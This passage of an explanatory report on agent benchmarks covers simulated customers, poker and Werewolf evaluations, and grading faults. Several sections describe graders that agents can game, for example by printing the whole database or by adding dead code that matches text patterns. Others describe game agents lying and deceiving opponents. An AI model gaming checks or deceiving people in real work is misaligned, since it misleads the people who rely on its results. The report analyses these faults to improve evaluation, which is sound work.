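| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% |

They credit the phone's tools for the lower telecom rates. The drop in total errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but critical errors fell only from six conversations in retail to three in telecom, which could be. Sorting errors into critical and benign also obscures the ones that matter most for hidden information. If a customer reveals everything at once, the task is still possible, so the error counts as benign even if the agent would have failed without that error.

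Letting a simulated customer leave discourages needless questions, but it can also make the score depend on how patient the customer model is. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), customers have emotions such as frustration or anxiety, and the attempt fails if they walk out because the agent keeps asking needless questions. The agent model GLM-5.3 solved 66.5% of the tasks in all three runs with GLM-5.2 as the customer, but only 31.7% with Qwen3-235B. Differences in patience may explain part of this gap, so the designer should set the customer's patience explicitly and test it.

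### The Carnegie Mellon study: 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested how closely simulated customers resemble people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. The participants read the customer's instructions, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2 and filled in a survey. The same agent then did the same tasks with each of 31 models playing the customer.

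The study compares customers on six dimensions. For communication style, information, clarification and reactions to errors, a program counts features of the customer's messages. If a feature has the value M for a simulator and H for people, their agreement is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite and 15.3% of people's were, so the agreement is 200 × 15.3 / 64.3 = 47.6. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, so the agreement is 6.7. The score for a dimension is the average over its features.

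The outcome score compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated customers and with human customers at five levels of task difficulty. The ratings score compares the simulated customers' survey answers with the human customers' answers. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six scores. The table shows the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and the agreement between different groups of people.

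| Dimension | Examples | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, very short replies | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | Share of words in the first two messages, number of identifiers | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Hedging, questions, pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcomes | Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
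| Ratings | Efficiency, smoothness, willingness to reuse the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | **92.7** | **76.0** |

About two thirds of the gap in the index comes from communication style and ratings. The information score matters more for a benchmark on hidden information, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on it with 88.9. That score is only a rough guide, because two of its four features measure message length and none records when the customer reveals the fact that decides the task.

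More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, except within the GPT series. The four models trained specifically to simulate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of attempts with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulators that volunteer information, keep cooperating after mistakes and never become truly frustrated.

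The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate these causes. People can also misread their instructions or mistype an order number, and the agent then fails the final-state check because of their mistake. In one pair of conversations about returning an air purifier, the person took eight turns and GPT-4o took three. Both gave a name and ZIP code when asked, and neither knew the order number. The person's conversation was longer partly because the agent failed to find the account on the first try.

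The size of the effect also depends on the simulator. Within the five difficulty levels, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the simulated user differed from its rate with people by 9.6 points on average. The rate differed by 8.1 points between groups of people, so GPT-4o came close to matching human outcomes, even though its style score was only 31.5.

Simulators also gave the agent generous ratings in the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and its answers showed clearly more willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly less likely than people to report that the task had succeeded.

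Asking the simulated user to behave more realistically didn't fix the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Its first two messages then contained 38% of its words, down from 43% and closer to the human 32%. But the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. GPT-5-mini's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from the agent's success rates with people.

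The human data has limits too. The participants were role-playing and had no real parcel or flight at stake. The study kept only the conversations that GPT-5 judged to follow the instructions well enough. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 wrongly rejected six of the 40 good ones. If GPT-5 tended to reject terse or careless people, the remaining participants are easier to deal with than real customers. A repeat with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent largely preserved the ranking of five simulators, but it included no new human conversations.

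### Why early disclosure does the most damage

A rude or wordy simulator can still test whether an agent asks the right question. A simulator that volunteers the answer can't. Suppose the refund depends on whether a neighbor took the parcel in, and an agent decides correctly only if it learns this. If the agent asks with probability q and the customer volunteers the fact with probability v, the agent succeeds with probability

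v + (1 − v)q

The table compares an agent that asks in 40% of conversations with one that asks in 80%.

| Customer volunteers the fact | Agent that asks 40% of the time | Agent that asks 80% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Half the time | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| 90% of the time | 94% | 98% | 4 points |

Early disclosure therefore raises both agents' scores and hides most of the difference between them, so the tasks no longer have task validity. Running more attempts makes the scores more precise but doesn't restore the difference.

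### Three attempts to control or check the simulator

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) deals with early disclosure by tightly limiting what the simulated user can say. Its tasks span simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. In one example, a user asks the agent to reschedule a family dinner, but her preferred time isn't in any of the services. The simulated user has a goal and a list of hidden facts, usually just one. It answers direct questions about those facts and declines all others. It may also correct a wrong value that the agent states, as long as the agent can still change the action.

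Human reviewers found no violations of these rules in 97 of 100 conversations. Given the sample size, the true share of conversations with violations could still be as high as about 8%. This result isn't directly comparable with the 40% to 47% error rates in τ-bench's domains, because a simulator that only answers questions has fewer ways to go wrong. The review also didn't test whether the simulator behaves like a real user.

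The results suggest that the hidden facts matter. In the tasks designed around missing information, 29.5% of attempts ended without a reply from the user. Only 4.7% of those succeeded, compared with 50.5% of the attempts in which the user replied. GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. But contacting the user doesn't prove that an agent asked well. Only 22 of 30 sampled first messages from Claude Fable 5 requested the missing fact.

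A simulated user that is given the grading criteria can also leak them in its feedback. To prevent this, *UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. A supervisor receives the criteria and grades the work, while the simulated user receives only the agent's visible work and a signal that the attempt has passed, failed or can continue. Another step removes any remaining hints from the user's feedback, and the user can send at most two follow-up messages.

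The signal can still help the agent. In the refund case, a real customer may accept the polite but wrong refusal. A supervisor who knows that the parcel came back would signal that the attempt can continue, and the simulated customer might then ask the agent to look again. The agent would learn that its decision was wrong without having doubted it. Chen and colleagues report that scores rise with each round of feedback and see this as evidence that feedback helps agents recover, but some of the rise could come from the signal. A designer could measure this by also running the tasks with a simulated user who doesn't receive the signal.

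Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, trained a system called *CUE*, meant to make user simulators more like real users. It turns a recorded conversation into a list of numbers describing how the user behaved, then converts the numbers into written instructions for whichever model plays the user. It can also generate new users by sampling new numbers.

Kantharuban and Mueller distinguish between a simulator sounding like a person and producing the same results as one. They tested whether simulators produce the same results using 483 conversations from the Carnegie Mellon study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's success rate with each simulator was from 61%. PPol and RealUserSim are earlier methods for giving simulators more realistic personas.

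| Model playing the customer | No persona | CUE | RealUserSim | PPol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 43 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 9 | 11 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 12 | 32 | 34 |

CUE beat the other persona methods, but compared with using no persona, it helped one model, made no difference to another and made the third worse. With GPT-5.4 Mini, PPol produced the conversations that a model judge found hardest to tell from human ones, but its success rate was the furthest from the human rate. A persona can make a simulated customer sound more natural while making the task harder or the customer less cooperative.

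A matching success rate isn't enough either, because a simulator could reach 61% by accident if it gave away facts in some conversations and contradicted its instructions in others. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore also compare why attempts failed. CUE's results on that comparison are also mixed relative to using no persona. They tested only one agent, so it's unknown whether a better-calibrated simulator would rank several agents as people do.

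### Scripted, model-played or human users

| | Scripted | Model-played | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing per run, but someone has to write every reply | About $0.06 per task in τ²-bench in 2025 | Recruitment, payment and screening for every round |
| Repeatability | The same input always gets the same reply | Replies vary between runs and between model versions | Every conversation differs |
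| Realism | Low | Fluent, but often too cooperative and too forthcoming | Highest, although paid participants are still acting |

A scripted user is best when the designer can predict what the agent will need to know. The script controls exactly when each fact appears, which makes it easy to write pairs of tasks that differ by one reply. But a script that sends fixed messages can't test whether an agent asks for missing information, as Yang and colleagues point out about Gaia2, whose user turns are scripted. A program that replies to certain questions can test this, but it may not recognize a good question in unexpected words and may wrongly fail the agent.

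Model-played users can interpret such questions, and they are cheap enough to run for thousands of conversations. They suit broad comparisons between agents, as long as every agent faces the same simulator. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 as the customer and Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1, so score differences between the two benchmarks may be partly due to the different customer models.

Only tests with real people can show how an agent copes with them. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then testing them with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to check whether the ranking holds. This seems the best use of a limited budget.

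The approaches also work well together. In τ²-bench, the phone's code stores the facts and a model chooses the wording. A designer could do the same for the refund tasks by having a program decide whether the agent's question entitles it to a fact. The program would give the customer model the fact only then, so the model couldn't reveal it early.

### Validating a simulator before release

1. **Write down every hidden fact and what the agent must do to get it.** Also specify what the customer should do if the agent asks something else, proposes a wrong action or repeats itself, and when the customer should leave.

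2. **Run simple agents against the simulator.** One should ask nothing about the hidden facts, one should ask only whether there is anything else it should know, and one should ask for each fact directly. The agent that asks nothing should do no better than guessing. The one that asks directly should get every fact. For the general question, the designer has to decide in advance whether it deserves an answer.

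3. **Try to make the simulator fail.** Testers should state wrong values, offer options that conflict with the instructions, ask the same question five times and ask the customer to reveal its instructions.

4. **Have two people read at least 100 conversations with real agents.** For each error, they should note whether it helped or hurt the agent, and for each hidden fact, whether the agent asked before the customer revealed it. Even if they find no errors in 100 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

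5. **Compare the simulator with people.** Use at least two agents of different ability, and check when customers reveal the facts, how often the agents succeed, why they fail and which agent does better. To detect a difference as large as 63.6% versus 77.8% with a probability of 80%, a designer needs about 160 conversations with people and as many with the simulator. Conversations used to improve the simulator shouldn't count toward this comparison.

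6. **Repeat the agent comparison with a second model as the customer.** If the ranking changes, find out which customer caused it before publishing either ranking. Then fix the model version and prompt, publish both along with the error rates, and repeat these checks whenever either one changes.

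## Hiding information in other players: poker, Werewolf and similar games

A simulated customer usually reveals a hidden fact when the agent asks the right question. An opponent in a game is at a disadvantage if it tells the truth, so it chooses what to reveal and may try to mislead the agent.

This changes how an agent should update its belief. In the refund tasks, the status "delivered" appears for 20% of the parcels that came back, whatever the agent does. In poker, the opponent decides how often to bet with a weak hand, and so decides how much a bet reveals. Suppose an opponent has a strong hand half the time and always bets with it, but also bets with a share x of weak hands. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is

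0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5x) = 1 / (1 + x)

If the opponent never bluffs, the probability that a bet comes from a strong hand is 100%. If the opponent bets with half of the weak hands, it is 67%, and if the opponent always bets, it stays at 50% and the agent learns nothing from the bet. The agent has to estimate from earlier play how often the opponent bets with weak hands, or respond in a way that works reasonably well however often that is. It also has to keep its own bets from revealing its cards.

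In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and share up to five face-up cards, dealt in three stages. Before the first stage and after each one, the players can bet, match a bet or fold, giving up the hand and the chips they have already bet. If neither player folds, the better hand wins. A *big blind* is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and researchers usually report winnings in big blinds per hundred hands.

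In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who know one another, and the rest are villagers. The werewolves kill someone each night, and each day the survivors discuss and vote to remove a player. Some villagers have special powers, such as learning one player's side each night. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers.

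### Why win rate is a weak measure

Luck can hide even a large difference in skill. In 2015, professional poker players played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico and won by more than nine big blinds per hundred hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. Even so, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016). The number of hands needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a lead of five big blinds per hundred hands would take about 260,000 hands to establish equally well.

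In team games, the result also depends on teammates. A villager who identifies a werewolf on the first day still loses if the others keep voting for innocent players, and a villager who votes at random can win with good teammates.

Finally, an agent's win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose agent A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half of its games. If two near-copies of B then join, A wins 65% of its games, each version of B wins 50%, and C wins 35%, although nobody's play has changed. Playing more games would make these percentages more precise but wouldn't restore the three-way tie.

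### Replaying the same deals with the seats swapped

One way to reduce the effect of luck is to play every deal twice, with the agents swapping cards and positions the second time. The invented results below are agent A's winnings in big blinds.

| Deal | A has the first hand | A has the second hand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | −30 | +5 |
| 2 | −25 | +27 | +1 |
| 3 | +12 | −18 | −3 |
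| **Average** | **+9** | **−7** | **+1** |

In the first deal, A wins 40 with the better cards, but B wins 30 with the same cards, so A did only slightly better. The first round alone would suggest that A wins nine big blinds per hand, and the second alone that A loses seven. Over both rounds, A wins an average of one. The averages for the three deals vary much less than the single results, so the designer needs fewer hands to compare the players.

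The agents must not remember the first round, or they would know each other's cards. Some luck remains, because an agent that bluffs at random may bluff in one round and not the other.

Larger tables need more seatings. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) sat ten models at one table and played ten sets of shuffles, each in ten random seatings, with 100 hands per game, or 10,000 hands in total. It later expanded to 17 models and 20,000 hands, with GPT-5.2 in first place. In one replayed deal, models that held the same pair of aces finished between 72 chips down and 467 chips up. Vals AI attributes the spread to the models' decisions, but the other nine players could also act differently each time, so one deal can't show which model played the aces best.

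### Correcting each result for luck

The second remedy, AIVAT, adjusts the result of a hand for the luck in it. Suppose a value estimate puts the agent's position at +8 big blinds if the last shared card is a heart and at 0 otherwise, and a quarter of the remaining cards are hearts. Before the card appears, the position is worth 0.25 × 8 = +2. The correction is the value before the card minus the value after it:

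- If a heart comes, the correction is 2 − 8 = −6. An agent that goes on to win 10 gets a score of 4.
- If another card comes, the correction is 2 − 0 = +2. An agent that goes on to lose 3 gets a score of −1.

The corrections average 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 2 = 0, so they don't bias the score over many hands. This holds even if the estimates are poor, although poor estimates remove less noise. For example, if the estimate for a heart were 20, the corrections would be −15 and +5, which also average zero with the same weights.

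Burch and colleagues extend the idea in two ways, which require knowing at least one player's exact strategy. They correct for that player's random choices, such as whether to bluff, as well as for the cards. They also average the result over all the cards the player might have held, weighted by how likely each is given the player's actions, instead of using only the cards the player did hold. This is fair because the other player never saw those cards and would have acted the same way. In their poker experiments, the method needed less than a tenth as many hands.

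A language model can't easily supply the exact probabilities of its own actions, so a benchmark needs an opponent that can supply its own. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) used their company's superhuman poker program as the opponent in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. The program approximates an *equilibrium*, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Each model played 5,000 hands against it. The table shows winnings, corrected for luck, in big blinds per hundred hands.

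| Agent | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Always fold | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Random actions | −284.9 ± 30.0 |

GPT-4 lost about twice as much as a reference agent that folds whenever it can. The best three models are too close together to rank, even after correction.

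The savings determine whether such a study is affordable. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports expert-level play by newer models in a poker-specific harness. It puts the cost of GPT-5.5 at about $0.30 per hand and estimates that uncorrected results would require about 30 times as many hands. A study that needs 5,000 corrected hands would therefore cost about $1,500, compared with about $45,000 without the correction.

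Even after correcting for luck, an agent's score depends on its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random. An agent that always plays rock breaks even against it, so a test against that opponent would not reveal the flaw. A person would win every round once they noticed the pattern. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has the same weakness, because their program doesn't adapt to its opponents. They found that GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards only with its best hands, so an attentive opponent could tell when it had one. The benchmark score doesn't include what such an opponent could win.

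### Game Arena: rating models against each other

In Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle, models play each other rather than a fixed program. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced its Werewolf and poker benchmarks in February. The eight highest-ranked poker models played a three-day knockout tournament of heads-up hold'em. In Werewolf, models play in teams and communicate in ordinary language.

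A knockout tournament measures skill poorly because one unlucky match can eliminate a strong player. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a ranking for chess, Game Arena's first game, that is separate from the exhibition bracket and based on more than a hundred matches between each pair of models.

The Werewolf leaderboard uses an *equilibrium rating*. *Reevaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* develops this kind of rating as an alternative to Elo. An Elo rating depends on results against the available opponents, so a higher one may not reflect real progress. Equilibrium ratings weight the opponents so that no agent can do better than average against the mix. With agents A, B and C, a third of the weight goes to A, a third to C, and a third to all versions of B combined. Every agent then scores 50% again, no matter how many copies of B join. A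 new agent with a really different style can still change the ratings.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in the Werewolf standings of January 22, 2026. Google has since released several newer models, so these standings don't show which model plays best now.

### MindGames: winning because opponents break the rules

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents and played 29,571 games. One track consisted of a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the word game Codenames, and Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among battlefields. The other track was Secret Mafia, a six-player game similar to Werewolf.

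The organizers rated agents with TrueSkill, which gives each agent a skill estimate, starting at 25, and a measure of uncertainty. A surprising result changes the estimate more than an expected one does. The table shows the winners of the final stage, when teams could no longer change their agents.

| Division | Three-game track | Secret Mafia |
|---|---|---|
| Small open models | In2AI, 34.2 | RLGaming, 27.2 |
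| No size limit | In2AI, 38.0 | Phoebus, 13.9 |

In2AI won both divisions of its track with the same trained model of 8 billion parameters, finishing ahead of agents built on GPT-5.

The Secret Mafia ratings are much harder to interpret. RLGaming's winning agent made an error in only four of its 130 games, but at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them, and 61 ended early because of an opponent's error. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve in a normal game. The agent may be good at deduction, but its rating largely reflects that it followed the rules when its opponents didn't. Its opponents were also unusually error-prone, since errors occurred in only about half of all Secret Mafia games in the final stage.

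Error rates depend on how each game handles mistakes. No errors were recorded in the prisoner's dilemma because the software replaced every invalid move with "cooperate". In Codenames, an illegal clue immediately ended the game. *MINDGAMES* recommends treating a ranking as a measure of how well agents survive other agents' failures if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends less than halfway through its expected length.

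A better solution is to estimate separately how often a model avoids timeouts and invalid moves, and how often it wins the games that finish properly. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* does this for about 38,000 matches.

Designers should also separate results by role. One MindGames team raised its win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its rate as a mafia member stayed between 88% and 96%. If results for both roles were combined, an agent that happened to be in the mafia more often would look stronger than an equally good one.

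To make later results comparable, the organizers released a frozen set of strong opponents that make few errors. A new agent plays against them in 96 Secret Mafia games balanced across seats and roles, and only the new agent's rating changes. Developers could still tune an agent to beat these opponents, so a good result should be confirmed against others.

### Scoring decisions inside the game

A designer can also look at what an agent did during the game. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses six games, including Werewolf, Diplomacy and StarCraft II, to score five abilities: strategic planning, real-time decisions, social reasoning, teamwork and learning from experience. Each ability's score is a weighted sum of several rescaled measures from the relevant games. This breakdown can reveal weaknesses that a win rate does not show, but the designers choose the weights, and different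 weights could reverse a close ranking.

In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare models' decisions with those of skilled Werewolf players. They transcribed more than 80 games from a Chinese television show about Werewolf and picked out decisive moments for the best player on the winning side. A model gets the information that player had and chooses among several moves. In one question, the player is a werewolf posing as a protector. The correct choice among the nine options is to hint that a teammate should sacrifice himself and to point out the two remaining opponents with special powers. A second test compares the model's votes with the player's.

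About half of the models scored below 0.50, with clear weaknesses in deception and in weighing alternative actions. A win rate would not reveal these weaknesses, since strong teammates can make up for them. Comparing votes with those of a skilled player also avoids penalizing a werewolf for voting against a teammate to look innocent.

However, the answer key counts the choices of the best player on the winning side as correct, so luck still has some effect on the scores. A different move that is equally good gets no credit. The model also never has to deal with the consequences of its choice.

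### An audit of suspicions and votes

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf with a DeepSeek model. The software gives each player only the information its role allows, because an agent that could read an opponent's private prompt would have nothing to infer. A separate program uses hand-written rules to turn claims, votes and deaths into probabilities for each player's role. The researchers can then compare the program's top suspect, that player's real role and the agent's action.

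In 200 pairs of games with the same random seeds, the villagers' side won 20.5% without the lists and 39.0% when every player received one. This difference is too large to be chance, but win rates alone don't show that the agents used the lists to find werewolves.

The audit makes that explanation doubtful. The agents' actions matched the top suspect on their list only 21% of the time. When only the villagers' side received lists, it won 25.3% of games, so giving the werewolves lists as well seems to have helped the villagers. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open.

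The 21% understates how much the villagers used their lists because it includes werewolves, whose lists correctly name their own teammates, and werewolves have good reason not to vote for each other. When only the villagers' side received lists, the match was 37%. The top suspect on those lists was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 38% for a random guess among the other players, so following the list every time would often have been wrong.

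The logs also show a specific change that can't be seen in the win rate. One villager, the witch, can poison a player. Without lists, witches used poison 29 times, 22 of them on their own side. With lists, they used it 11 times, four of them on their own side. They poisoned seven werewolves in each case, so the improvement came entirely from poisoning fewer villagers.

The suspicions come from the rules, so the study doesn't measure the model's own beliefs. A designer could measure them by asking each agent for its probabilities before every vote and grading those with a scoring rule.

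### QUACK: checking what players say against the log

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether players' statements are true. Five crew members and one impostor move around a map of ten rooms. The crew do tasks while the impostor tries to kill them, and in meetings everyone discusses what they saw and votes on whom to remove. A language model breaks each statement into claims, such as "I was in the storage room" or "I saw Alice there", and a program checks them against the game's log. In a sample of 200 claims, human reviewers agreed with both the extraction and the verdict in 199 cases.

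The table shows how three models did as the crew, with 90 games each.

| Crew | Games won | False claims about places and sightings | Accusations with no basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% | 12.2% |

An accusation counts as baseless here if the accuser saw nothing to support it and nobody had named the suspect earlier in the meeting. GPT-5.5 won most often, although its lead over Claude could be due to chance. But about one in six of its claims about places and sightings was false. A crew can win despite such errors partly because it doesn't have to find the impostor. It can also win by finishing its tasks or surviving until time runs out.

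A model's results as the crew also don't predict its results as the impostor. Claude won 13.3% of its games as the impostor and Gemini won 32.2%, although Claude's crew did slightly better than Gemini's. A simpler voting game, *Carrot-Parsnip*, also gave some evidence that models better at detecting deception aren't necessarily better at deceiving.

About 22% of the impostors' checkable claims were false, and almost all of these contradicted the log outright instead of bending the truth. Yuan and colleagues see this as crude lying, but an outright lie about an empty room may be safe because the other players can't read the log. After meetings in which the impostor told a checkable lie, the crew removed the impostor 75% of the time. A benchmark can use the log to check whether a claim is false, but it needs the other players' reactions to measure whether the lie worked.

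### Training on wins alone

If wins are a poor measure of skill, they should also be a poor training signal. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six games. The model received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise, while the other players stayed fixed.

The results were unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In the team game Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the whole run. It averaged about 0.61 in Secret Hitler, where elections and policies leave clearer evidence of who is on which side. According to the paper, training on wins alone does not reliably produce general social-deduction ability.

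Rewarding a narrower skill worked better. Training Qwen2.5-7B to work out players' hidden sides from transcripts raised its accuracy from about 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon and from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf. This fits with In2AI's approach in MindGames, which assigned rewards to decisions with observable consequences.

The models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might learn more from wins. The paper also marks one model's Avalon curve as a placeholder for an unfinished run. Still, the comparison supports scoring role identification and winning separately, since an agent can get better at identifying roles without winning more.

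### Does skill in these games carry over to practical work?

Kelly claims that Werewolf tests the abilities agents need to work with people and other agents in companies, including communication, negotiation and dealing with ambiguity. Vals AI is more cautious and describes its poker benchmark as a complement to conventional tests, not a substitute for evaluation on professional tasks.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* provides some evidence of a connection between games and other tasks. It uses the skills it estimates from games to predict performance on tasks such as solving mathematical problems. But more capable models tend to do better at most things, so a correlation with mathematics doesn't show that skill at reading poker opponents helps an agent read a difficult supplier. To show that, researchers would need to compare models of similar general ability, or train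 a model on a game and test whether its practical work improves.

The games also differ from most work. Werewolf players know that someone is lying, and usually how many people are. A shop's agent mostly deals with honest customers and would do harm by treating them all as suspects. Werewolf also rewards an agent for deceiving others, which a shop should not want its agent to do. Poker has fixed rules, and one player's gain is another's loss, while a good negotiation can benefit both sides.

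A designer can test how an agent handles a dishonest party at work by putting one into a work task. In the refund case, an independent seller who would lose $80 might write that the customer still has the parcel. This message would be true in half the tasks and false in the other half, where the log shows that the parcel came back.

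## Grading the result, and what audits of published benchmarks found

In the task with the independent seller, the designer knows whether the parcel came back, so the right decision is fixed before any agent starts. The grader still has to check whether the agent made that decision, and the evidence may be a changed database, a list of tool calls or a message. Benchmarks mostly use four methods for this, and each leads to different kinds of errors.

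### Four grading methods

Besides final-state checks and model judges, designers use required-action checks and text matching. Required-action checks look for particular tool calls, sometimes in a fixed order. Text matching searches the agent's answer for a word or number. The table shows how each could go wrong in the refund tasks.

| Method | False pass | False fail | Several valid routes |
|---|---|---|---|
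| Final-state check | The agent ends without opening the log, in a task where no refund is due | The agent pays $80 as two payments of $40, and the expected state has one payment | Accepts every route to the expected state, but no other valid end state |
| Required actions | The agent makes every required call, then pays a second time | The agent learns from the warehouse record, not the order log, that the parcel came back | Rejects every route that the designer did not list |
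| Text matching | The agent writes that it could either refund the $80 or refuse | The agent writes "eighty dollars" and the grader searches for "80" | Ignores the route, but rejects unlisted wordings |
| Model judge | The agent confidently reports a refund that it never made | The agent pays correctly but curtly, and the judge dislikes its tone | Can accept a route nobody foresaw, but may decide differently next time |

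A final-state check is attractive mainly because it leaves the agent free to choose its route. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, note that many trajectories can be correct as long as they reach the target state. They add that τ-bench can also check actions and messages but excludes those checks from the main score in most tasks.

Two correct attempts can end in different states, so the designer has to list every acceptable state or compare only the fields that matter. If the grader compares too few fields, wrong results can pass. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-processing task from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam in which the grader compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to. An agent gets full marks even if it assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Zhu and colleagues recommend that the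 expected state also cover things that should stay unchanged, so that the grader detects damage elsewhere.

Required-action checks suit rules about procedure, such as verifying a customer's identity before moving any money. They become unwieldy when the order of actions doesn't matter, because n independent actions can be done in n! sequences. A corrected answer key for one τ-bench retail task lists only five of the six possible sequences for three independent returns. Gaia2's grader avoids this problem by requiring a particular order only where one action depends on another.

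Agents can easily satisfy text-matching checks, by accident or on purpose. Zhu and colleagues found that the graders for 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks search the agent's messages for text copied from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database passes them. In a survival-analysis task from Agents' Last Exam, the grader looks for five text patterns in the agent's script. A single line of code that never runs can contain all five, and a script with that line passes even if it replaces the survival times with random numbers.

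Model judges handle varied wording better, but not reliably. In WebArena, where some questions have no answer, the judge accepted an empty reply to those questions. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use across many services, has one model judge for all 500 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues fed it answers whose correctness they knew:

- Given the reference answer word for word, the judge accepted every claim in 475 tasks, so it wrongly faulted a perfect answer in 25.
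- It rejected a correct paraphrase in 47 tasks.
- Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%. It rejected numbers that were 4% off in 100 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off in 40.
- When it scored the same answer twice at the setting meant to minimize randomness, its verdict changed in 72 tasks.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues published their terms "task validity" and "outcome validity" in July 2025 as part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They based it on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience of building benchmarks. It has three parts:

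- **Task validity** covers the tools, the environment and the answer key. For example, each task should start from a clean environment, the agent should have no access to the answers, and a program should be able to solve the task.
- **Outcome validity** has separate questions for each grading method. For a final-state check, they ask whether the expected state includes every result a successful attempt could produce, and whether it is complex enough that a trivial change can't produce it.
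- **Reporting** asks whether the designers publish their data and code, explain what the benchmark measures, estimate how much known faults affect the scores, and give statistical uncertainty and suitable baselines.

They then assessed ten benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

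These counts measure how common faults are but not how much they matter, since a single unmet item can have a large effect. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured the effect of several faults. In the best-known result, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

As with the fifty refusals in the refund example, comparing databases more carefully would not have prevented this, because an agent that reads the fare rules and refuses to change a ticket leaves the database in the same state as one that crashes on startup. To tell the two apart, the grader also needs to check that the agent looked up the reservation or told the customer about the refusal.

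Other faults lowered scores. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some of which use live websites. By the time of the assessment, changes to those sites had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which made one leading agent's score in that part 28 points too low.

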